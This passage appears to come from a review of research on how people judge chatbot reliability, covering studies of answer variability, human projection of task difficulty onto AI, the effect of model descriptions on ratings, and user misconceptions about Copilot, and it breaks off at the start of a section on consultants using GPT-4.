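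*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested what happens when people can see this variation. Nineteen people at a university, nearly all students, each considered one question and saw GPT-4's answers in three forms: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. The questions were who invented the lightbulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how an engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance, and a riddle about three girls.

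A single answer to the riddle can be misleading. The task is to work out which of the girls has an elder brother. Keira has a brother, but she is the eldest child in her family. Olive is the youngest in hers, but she has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, who is the youngest in her family and has a brother. The paper reproduces a set of ten answers, of which eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. Two of the eight then contradict themselves by saying that Clarissa has an elder brother.

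Seeing ten answers helped some participants notice the problem. One said they would be inclined to trust a single answer, but that a bunch of different ones showed the model had no idea. Others drew the opposite conclusion. A participant who read about the lightbulb took the differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge, and one who read the career advice thought varied answers seemed more human.

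Participants also took agreement among answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. Swoopes and colleagues ask what would happen if a model gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. This happened with the riddle, where anyone who went by the majority of the ten answers would have wrongly chosen Keira.

Repeating a question tests whether the answer is stable, not whether it is right, and reveals little about how the chatbot would do on other questions. A chatbot with an 80% success rate might get four questions in five right every time and the fifth wrong every time, or it might have an 80% chance of getting each one right. Asking again exposes errors only in the second case.

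The ten answers had no statistically significant effect on participants' ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With 19 participants, the study was likely to detect only a large effect. Most participants were studying computer science, so the interviews don't reliably indicate how common each reaction would be among lay users. But the interviews do show that the same evidence of instability can raise one person's opinion of a chatbot and lower another's.

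### The human generalization function

People rarely ask a chatbot the same question ten times, and they can't try every task, so they infer from the answers they have seen how it will do on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to make this inference the human generalization function and measured it in a large survey.

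Write $b(x\mid f)$ for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that a model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly. The person then sees how the model answered a different question, $x'$, and now holds the belief $b(x\mid x',f)$. The change is

$$\Delta(x\mid x',f)=b(x\mid x',f)-b(x\mid f)$$

If someone thinks a chatbot has a 60% chance of solving a calculus problem and raises this to 75% after watching it solve a sum, the change is 15 percentage points.

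These beliefs matter because people use them to choose tasks. An ordinary test of a model fixes the questions in advance and counts the right answers. In use, the questions depend on what people think the model can do, so Vafa and colleagues define its performance as

$$\text{performance in use}=\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of people's questions to the model that are question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model raises $t$. But it can also change $h$, and if people start giving it questions it can't answer, the total can fall.

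Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. A narrow model answers every arithmetic question correctly and no others. A broad model is at least as good on every question, since it answers all the arithmetic questions correctly and all those in multivariable calculus too. But it fails every question in single-variable calculus, which most people would consider easier than multivariable calculus.

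Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. After a few exchanges, the user sees that the narrow model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. The user sees the broad model succeed at arithmetic and advanced calculus, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it all the questions.

| | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right | 100 | 200 |
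| Wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Performance in use | 100% | 67% |

Performance in use is worse with the broad model, but the user also gets 100 more right answers. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth $-c$, the narrow model is worth 100 to the user and the broad one $200-100c$, so the broad model is the worse choice only if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. A user who knew the broad model's weak spot could get 200 right answers from it and no wrong ones.

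Vafa and colleagues also prove a more general result about pairs of models in which the better one correctly answers every question that the weaker one does. When the better model makes at least one mistake and the weaker one gets at least one question right, some way of choosing tasks will make the weaker model do better in use. The proof gives the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it gets right. This shows that a reversal is possible but not that real users cause one, which is why the survey matters.

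### How one answer changes beliefs

Vafa and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. They did this for 15 pairs of questions, which typically took 12 minutes.

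The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections that researchers use to test language models. MMLU is the collection of exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues also used, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning problems meant to be difficult for models. The final dataset has 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs, respondents did not change their estimate after seeing the answer. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic. But some respondents may have kept their estimate because that took the least effort, and the survey can't distinguish this from a considered judgment.

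Because random pairs so rarely changed beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would. They retrained it after each of seven survey stages so that later respondents saw more pairs likely to change their beliefs. On a final set of 492 pairs, it separated those that changed beliefs from those that did not with a discrimination score (AUC) of 0.81. Predictions based only on whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised the score to 0.69. People's inferences therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about. The score of 0.81 is somewhat inflated because the researchers took the test pairs from the two extremes of the predictor's own ranking and left out the uncertain cases in the middle.

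Errors were more likely than successes to change beliefs. Across 10,000 random pairs, the predictor's average estimate of the chance of a change was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The actual survey responses show the same pattern.

Respondents who gave more weight to errors than to successes may have been reasoning well, because a person who expects a right answer learns more from a wrong one. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will answer the observed question correctly, consistency requires that an error lower their confidence in its answer to the other question by four times as much as a success would raise it. Many of the questions were also multiple choice, which made a success less informative because it could have been a lucky guess.

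The difficulty of the questions also affected how people changed their beliefs. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent said they changed their belief because the model "had a problem with an easy question". This inference would be sound if made about a person. Human projection, the assumption that what predicts a person's performance also predicts a machine's, would explain why people make it about a chatbot.

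Users can be badly wrong when they infer from one answer how a model will do on another task. Respondents who saw a right answer to a question about income and saving became more confident that the model could do a short sum with negative numbers. Llama 2 70B, a large model from Meta, got the economics question right but the sum wrong. It also worked out which position Claire ended up playing after a series of swaps in a football team but failed an almost identical problem about Alice, which a user relying on ordinary ideas of expertise would not expect.

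### Do better models do worse in use?

The most striking claim in the paper is that more capable models can do worse in use when mistakes are costly. To test it, Vafa and colleagues asked eight models the same questions and compared the results with the beliefs people would hold after seeing one earlier answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the belief, each pair scores

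$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones both earn points, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily wrong answers count relative to right ones. The researchers rescale the average score to between 0 and 1. Each $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief that it will answer correctly is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. A 50% threshold corresponds to $\alpha=1$, and a 99% threshold to $\alpha=99$.

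| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores highest at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%, while the reverse is true of Alpaca, a small model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models where they fail.

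The reversal appears only at very strict thresholds. GPT-4 still leads at 90%, where a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a right one. On a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, GPT-4 leads even at 95% and comes last only at 99%. The finding may matter for someone who wants medical advice, but it is no reason to prefer a weaker model for everyday tasks where mistakes do little harm.

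The gap at 99% is also small. At that threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt about the answers the model got wrong. The scores of 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca mean that people would have given either model's wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs, and the paper gives no margins of error. If GPT-4 got 100 of the 500 questions wrong and beliefs about those had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its score would be about 0.02, more than the gap of 0.013. Larger models in general, not only GPT-4, do tend to score lower at 99%, but the exact ranking is uncertain.

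Another problem is that the beliefs in this comparison are estimates, since no respondent judged these 500 pairs for each model. The researchers used the BERT predictor to estimate how likely each belief was to change, and scaled the beliefs using the survey's averages after right and wrong answers. These estimates are bound to be cruder than the beliefs of a person who had read both questions.

Much of the table would look similar if people didn't generalise at all. Someone who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right, whatever they had seen, would produce a score at the 50% threshold of 0.57 for a model that is right 85% of the time and 0.47 for one that is right 35% of the time. These are close to the scores of GPT-4 and Alpaca. At the 99% threshold, both models would score about 0.4. So GPT-4's lead at 50% could come almost entirely from its accuracy, even if its strengths and weaknesses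 match people's expectations no better than other models' do.

The low score at 99% may also have a simple cause. A more accurate model is more likely to have answered the observed question correctly, and people who see a correct answer become more confident, even about questions the model will fail. A model that got everything wrong would do well on this measure, because people would see only errors and doubt it. A model scores well when people can anticipate its failures, which is useful when mistakes have serious consequences but is only part of what makes a model worth using.

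The score also averages beliefs without applying the threshold to them, so it does not simulate anyone's decisions. A user who insisted on 99% confidence would not rely on a model that they gave a 60% chance of succeeding. To show that people get worse results from a better model, an experiment would have to let them choose the tasks and then count the mistakes.

Real users also know more than the survey's respondents did. They usually know which product they are using, and they see more than one answer and can ask follow-up questions. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only inferences from a single answer, and that the rule people use to make these inferences may change as they understand the models better.

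### Generalising about people and about machines

People might make the same mistakes when they judge other people. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles. Fifteen people supplied 300 answers, and language models answered the same kinds of question. Respondents then saw one answer and predicted another, without knowing whether a person or a model had given them.

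Respondents predicted people's performance better than models' performance. When they were more confident that a person would answer correctly, the person was right more often. This relation was less clear for models. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports as a general finding that participants did quite well with humans and much worse with models, but the evidence covers only two kinds of question and 585 pairs.

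Since respondents didn't know whose answers they were seeing, they had to apply the same rule to people and models. The results therefore suggest that this rule works better for people than for models. The experiment didn't test whether people would use a better rule if they knew they were dealing with a chatbot. Rambachan suggests in the MIT article that people may improve simply by using language models more, though that depends on what they learn from longer use.

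In a later study, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants looked up facts using answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Afterwards, they tended to credit language models with less cognitive capacity. A short series of tasks can thus change people's general view of the technology, though the study measured beliefs about mental capacities, not expectations about which tasks a model would get right.

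Researchers can make a similar mistake when they use language models to stand in for human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's responses resemble people's, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared the predictions of models and people on new scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios and found that the models' answers did not consistently stay in line with people's. The paper argues that there is no theoretical basis for assuming that ability on a test extends to different inputs. Researchers trained in how models work can still make this mistake, although their training makes it easier to think of rewording the question.

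The eight models that Vafa and colleagues compared are now old, and their ranking is no guide to current ones. But as models improve, a short session becomes less likely to reveal their limits. A chatbot that fails one task in four gets ten in a row right only 6% of the time, so most users soon see it fail. One that fails one task in fifty gets ten in a row right 82% of the time, so most users finish a ten-task session without seeing an error that might help them learn where its limits are.

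## Expecting the machine to find hard what people find hard

People who have seen only a few of a chatbot's answers often predict the rest as they would for another person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. They mainly study the assumption that an AI finds hard what people find hard. Someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly do a simple sum, but a chatbot's abilities are uneven, so it may solve the equation and still get the sum wrong.

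### Ability and difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, $\theta$, within a subject such as mathematics. Each task has a difficulty, $\delta$, and the chance of success, $p(\theta,\delta)$, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests use such models to estimate pupils' ability from their answers.

People know roughly how hard a task is for other people, $\delta_H$, but not how hard it is for the AI, $\delta_A$. In the theory, the difficulty they perceive is a mixture of the two:

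$$\tilde\delta_A=\lambda\,\delta_H+(1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

The degree of projection, $\lambda$, ranges from 0, where people correctly judge which tasks are hard for the AI, to 1, where they assume that the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

An easy failure then counts heavily against the AI's ability, because an able performer would rarely make such a mistake. A hard success counts heavily in its favour, because a weak performer would rarely manage it. For an invented example, suppose that a strong AI solves 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak AI solves 80% and 20%. A user initially thinks that the two are equally likely. After one failure on an easy task, the chance that the AI is strong is

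$$\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.5\times0.02+0.5\times0.20}\approx 9\%$$

The same calculation gives the other results:

| What the user sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Chance that it solves another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Easy task right | 55% | 42% |
| Hard task right | 75% | 50% |
| Hard task wrong | 33% | 33% |
| Easy task wrong | 9% | 24% |

This reasoning is sound if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. But suppose that a strong AI solves 90% of all tasks and a weak one 50%, regardless of how hard people find them. One failure should then lower the chance that the AI is strong from 50% to 17%, whether the task was easy or hard for people. A user who relied on the table would lower their estimate too much after a failure on an easy task and too little after a failure on a hard one.

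### Predicting answers to school mathematics

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. They measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered every question once in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and got about one question in five wrong at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

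Another 911 people then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants also tried to solve the questions themselves, which gave them a sense of how hard each one was. They earned more for accurate predictions, and the instructions did not mention difficulty.

| | Predictions about a person | Predictions about ChatGPT |
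|---|---|---|
| Average expected success | 64% | 80% |
| Expected success on the easiest questions | about 85% | about 90% |
| Expected success on the hardest questions | about 30% | about 65% |
| Slope with difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |

The slope of −0.32 means that confidence in ChatGPT fell by 3.2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who fail a question. Participants were almost exactly right about ChatGPT's average success, but they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Asking them only how often ChatGPT gets school mathematics right would not have revealed this error.

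On the same scale as the predictions, the estimated slope of ChatGPT's success rate against question difficulty was about −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.1. Its true success rate may therefore have fallen slightly on harder questions, but probably less steeply than participants expected.

The slope for ChatGPT was about half the slope for people. Participants may have projected difficulty only partly, or they may have projected it fully onto a performer they thought was better at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, at least in part. Among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope was −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT. This comparison is inconclusive because very high estimates have little room to vary, and 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%.

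The researchers also tested how one result changes beliefs. About 800 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw how it did on a different question, and then revised their estimates. A success raised confidence by about 13 points more if the observed question was hard than if it was easy. A failure lowered confidence by about 5 points more if the question was easy. Both differences fit the theory. The difference after successes may be larger partly because the hard question people saw was more like the one they were predicting.

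GPT-3.5's performance showed no clear relation to difficulty. People expected performance to fall as difficulty rose, a finding about how people reason rather than about the model.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

If ability is a single quantity, an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux show that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI will therefore never settle on using it for only one of two kinds of task. The results from that kind will persuade them either to use the AI for both or to give it up. People who give it up may never go back to it, because they no longer see results that might correct their low opinion of it.

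Their second experiment gave participants a series of 60 mathematics problems, half of them easy for people and half hard. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. For every problem, participants chose either a random person or the AI and saw whether their choice got it right. At the end they decided who would answer ten more problems of each kind. The success rates imply these expected scores:

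| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

One group saw the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. The other saw a "black box", which the instructions described without human references. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

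These figures come from only 117 people, and the gap in choosing the AI for everything amounts to about eleven people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box group also chose the AI for everything less often, but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people. In the later sample, the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level.

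Humanlike presentation can lead people to misjudge an AI by raising their expectations overall and by making them expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The experiment offers some evidence of both effects. Participants expected less of the black box from the start, but this accounted for only part of the difference in their final choices. By the end, beliefs about the AI's performance on easy and hard problems were still linked in the Morgan group, but not in the black-box group.

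The experiment does not show which part of the presentation mattered, because the name, logo, typing effect and wording all changed together. The term "black box" may also have served as a warning that the AI was hard to predict, so a plainly designed chatbot without that label might not have the same effect.

Projection was also far from complete. Even in the Morgan group, most people used the AI only for hard problems, a strategy that someone who fully projected difficulty would not settle on. The usual mistake, using the AI for everything, led to only 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20. The loss would be larger if the AI were much worse than people at the easy tasks.

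### Useless answers to parents' questions

People project more than difficulty onto chatbots. When a person misunderstands a question, others judge how understandable the mistake was. Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, to test whether people judge a chatbot's misunderstandings the same way.

Dewey matches a user's question to one of a set of prepared questions and shows its answer, which human staff have checked. When Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. Someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where to install the seat or which brand of baby food is best. These answers are equally useless, but a person could more easily mistake the question for one about installing the seat.

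The researchers labelled about 2,200 real conversations and looked for pairs in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question in different ways. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way. In each of the final five pairs, the two answers matched in usefulness but differed clearly in how reasonable the misunderstanding was.

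In the main experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were relatively reasonable for 451 of them and unreasonable for the other 454. Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but the drop was 80% larger in the group that saw unreasonable answers. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

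Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. Those are only about 15 and 6 people, so the result for actual use is much less certain than the result for the choice of link.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the larger loss of confidence was unjustified, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful and the odd mistakes came from the same chatbot as the reasonable ones. But participants had seen only five answers, and a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse than one that confuses a seat's brand with its position. The experiment shows that people respond to the kind of mistake as well as to how useful the answer was. Because it tested only one chatbot, it can't show whether odd mistakes indicate lower accuracy across chatbots.

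### Errors on easy and hard diagrams

A later experiment on the same question gave a different result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

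Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each successful diagram earned them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and participants could use the tool at that price if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

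One secondary measure did move in the expected direction. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks, and easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard errors did. The evidence is weak, since the p-value was 0.036 on a one-sided test and would be about 0.07 on the more usual two-sided test. An exploratory analysis also found that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not predicted this.

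The disagreement with the mathematics experiment is smaller than it looks. In that experiment, failure on an easy problem lowered confidence by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one, a difference worth 2.5 cents when success pays 50 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, twice as large. Their margin of error runs from about one cent in the opposite direction to three or four cents in the expected direction. The data therefore make a large effect unlikely but are compatible with one as big as in the mathematics experiment.

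The tasks also differed in ways that could reduce the effect. The mathematics questions ranged from ones almost everyone solves to ones most adults get wrong, while most people could draw even the hardest diagram with a little patience. Participants saw ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to infer the tool's general ability from a single mistake. They also wrote their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so their bids partly reflected confidence in themselves.

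The main test also averaged each person's bids across all the new diagrams. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams and learned the pattern might bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, but their average bid could stay the same.

### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing between alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Alignment makes clarity easier because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs fewer examples. Clarity can also come from long experience or from a pattern that is easy to notice.

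People may not mind a machine whose errors differ from a person's, as long as they can predict those errors. They readily rely on a calculator, for example, which is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, because they know what it does. Errors on the simplest diagrams matched expectations less than errors on the most complex ones did, but the two patterns were about equally easy to spot, which could explain why the bids were so similar.

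The study did not test this explanation, since it never varied how easy the pattern was to notice. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would test it, for instance by making errors depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

The distinction fits the earlier experiments fairly well. In the delegation task, the black-box group made better choices than the Morgan group only in the sample where labels showed which problems were harder for people. The parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food could not tell which questions it would misunderstand next, and many lost interest in it. Neither study was designed to make these comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

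### Predicting a chatbot's choices from one's own

People also project their own preferences onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) studied this with economic decisions that have no single right answer, such as how much money to risk on a bet. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine such decisions, then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot instructed to choose for a human user. The chatbot's choices came from GPT-4o, which had to answer without written reasoning.

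| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the bet, people expected GPT-4o to differ from them in the opposite direction from how it actually did.

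Participants also projected their own choices onto the chatbot. When one participant gave away ten more tokens than another, the first also predicted, on average, that the chatbot would give away about 3.5 more. The same link appeared in a problem participants had never faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating remembered answers. He and colleagues stated both hypotheses before collecting any data, in the preregistration *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025).

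The gap between GPT-4o's choices and people's may close in newer models, but the link between people's own choices and their predictions is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot does. If a generous person and a selfish one predict different answers from the same chatbot to the same question, at least one must be wrong.

People's own choices also influence how they predict each other. This influence was slightly stronger when 300 other participants predicted the average choice of people instead of a chatbot. But their predictions were much more accurate, because other people resembled them more than GPT-4o did.

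These results concern what a chatbot would choose, not what it can do, so they are only indirect evidence about capability limits. But the practical risk is similar. In a mathematical model, He and colleagues show that people who overestimate how closely an AI shares their preferences delegate too many decisions to it. Improving the AI can even leave these people worse off, if they respond by delegating decisions that the AI still makes badly.

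### When projection is a reasonable default

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human projection is always a mistake. Most users know little about how a chatbot works or what its developers trained it on, so human performance is a natural starting point for predicting what it can do. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid false inferences but would need many more examples.

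How good this starting point is depends on how strongly difficulty for people predicts difficulty for the model. Suppose that a user is right about a chatbot's average success but expects it to fall with slope $s$ as difficulty for people rises, while the true slope is $b$ (both written as positive numbers). If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of difficulty across tasks, the average squared errors are

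$$\text{with projection: } (s-b)^2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{ignoring difficulty: } b^2\sigma^2$$

Projection predicts the chatbot's success better than ignoring difficulty does whenever $b>s/2$. In the mathematics experiment, $s$ was 0.32, so projection is better if the chatbot's success falls by more than 1.6 points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who fail. The estimate for ChatGPT 3.5 is about 1 point, but its margin of error includes 1.6. Ignoring difficulty might therefore have improved participants' predictions only slightly, even in an experiment designed to expose projection.

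On some tasks, difficulty for people is a useful guide to a chatbot's accuracy. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, for instance, GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions only up to medium difficulty, so a user would have been right to trust it more on easier ones.

The assumption that tasks hard for people are also hard for a chatbot is least reliable when users compare different kinds of tasks. People find research-level mathematics very hard and counting objects in a picture easy. A user who assumed the same of GPT-6 Astra would expect it to count well and fail at the mathematics, but it is stronger at the mathematics than at counting.

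## Whether expectations, practice and expertise change the judgement

Before people first use a chatbot, they have usually heard about it from an advertisement, a friend or a ranking of models. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested whether such descriptions still affect people's opinion of a model after they have worked with it (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026).

### What people are told beforehand

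The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they were really using. Another third read about a weaker model from the same company, and the rest read about a better one, so some people used GPT-3.5 thinking it was GPT-5.

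Participants then did three tasks with the model, each for at least five minutes. They tried to recreate a picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model before and after the session. The ratings before use followed the description:

| Description on the page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
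|---|---|---|
| A better model than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The paper's description of the procedure puts this first questionnaire before the page about the model. If that order were correct, the page could not have affected the answers. The order is probably a mistake in the write-up, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one in the intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009).

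After the three tasks, the gap between the groups had narrowed but not closed. People who had read an inflated description of their model lowered their ratings, and people who had read a deflated one raised them. The remaining gap is surprising because two-thirds of the people with an inflated description were using the weakest model in its family, and two-thirds of those with a deflated one were using the strongest, so model quality should have pushed the ratings the other way.

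The description of the model did not significantly affect the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they actually used, but it did affect how they worked. When inventing phrases, people who expected a better model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their final phrases stayed closer to the model's wording. People who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a collaboration.

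Morabito and colleagues then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The figures below are correlations, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect relation.

| | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence about working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

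People changed their minds according to how the session had felt, and hardly at all according to how good the work was. The evidence that quality mattered so little is weaker. With 162 people, the measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.26. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only loosely with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.30, about the same as between the raters themselves. Noisy grades make any real relation look smaller. The procedure also didn't give participants their grades, so they had only their own impression of the work to go on.

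Judgements about expectations also overlap with ratings. Someone who has just said that a model fell short of expectations will naturally rate it lower a few minutes later, and the correlation doesn't show whether the disappointment or the low opinion came first.

The effect of the description did not depend on how often people used chatbots or how comfortable they were with them. This is evidence against the idea that general experience protects people from a sales pitch, at least over a single session. The experiment can't show whether people's final ratings were accurate, because there is no correct intelligence score to compare a rating of 5.3 out of 7 with.

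### A chatbot inside a browser

Many people now come across chatbots inside other products, with less information about the model than that introductory page gave. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot, running on GPT-4, in the Edge browser. The participants knew other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot. They thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

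Most of them thought Copilot was a search engine that summarises its results. This is close to how it works, since Copilot searches the web before it answers and displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". But their experience of web search also led them to expect the same question to get the same answer later if the sources had not changed, so they underestimated how much a chatbot's answers vary.

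Nearly everyone had a method for writing prompts, and the methods contradicted each other. Some included as much detail as possible because they thought it would produce a more detailed answer. Others split the request into short prompts because they thought Copilot would miss details in a long one. They had picked up these methods from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the company.

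When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own prompt. They were sometimes right, since rewording a request can make it succeed. But a user who blames the prompt for every failure will never lower their opinion of the chatbot.

Citations reassured people who did not open them. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, trusted a link because it seemed to come from a health service trust. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training called "Sage and Thyme" in talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical. However, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment with 308 people described earlier. Links can help readers who follow them or notice that they look odd, but the London interviews suggest that many people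 will do neither.

These were 20 students, 17 of them women, so the interviews can't establish how common any of these beliefs are.

### Three different errors

Seymour's participants were judging the chatbot, but people who work with a chatbot also judge their own ability and their performance with its help. Suppose Mara solves 60% of a set of problems alone, a chatbot solves 80%, and Mara solves 75% with its help. She misjudges the tool if she thinks it solves 95%, herself if she thinks she would solve 85% alone, and the joint result if she thinks she has solved 90% with its help.

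She can make one of these mistakes without the others. For example, she could know the chatbot's success rate exactly and still ignore its good suggestions because she thinks she is better than the chatbot. Copying its answers would get her 75% right, clearly more than she can get alone, though she might never notice.

### Consultants on a task the model got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a subject well protects people against a chatbot's mistakes. Its participants were 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. The journal version came out in March 2026, but the experiment dates from 2023 and used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April that year. The consultants were experts in business problems, but most had no special knowledge of how language models work, so in that respect they were much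 like other users.

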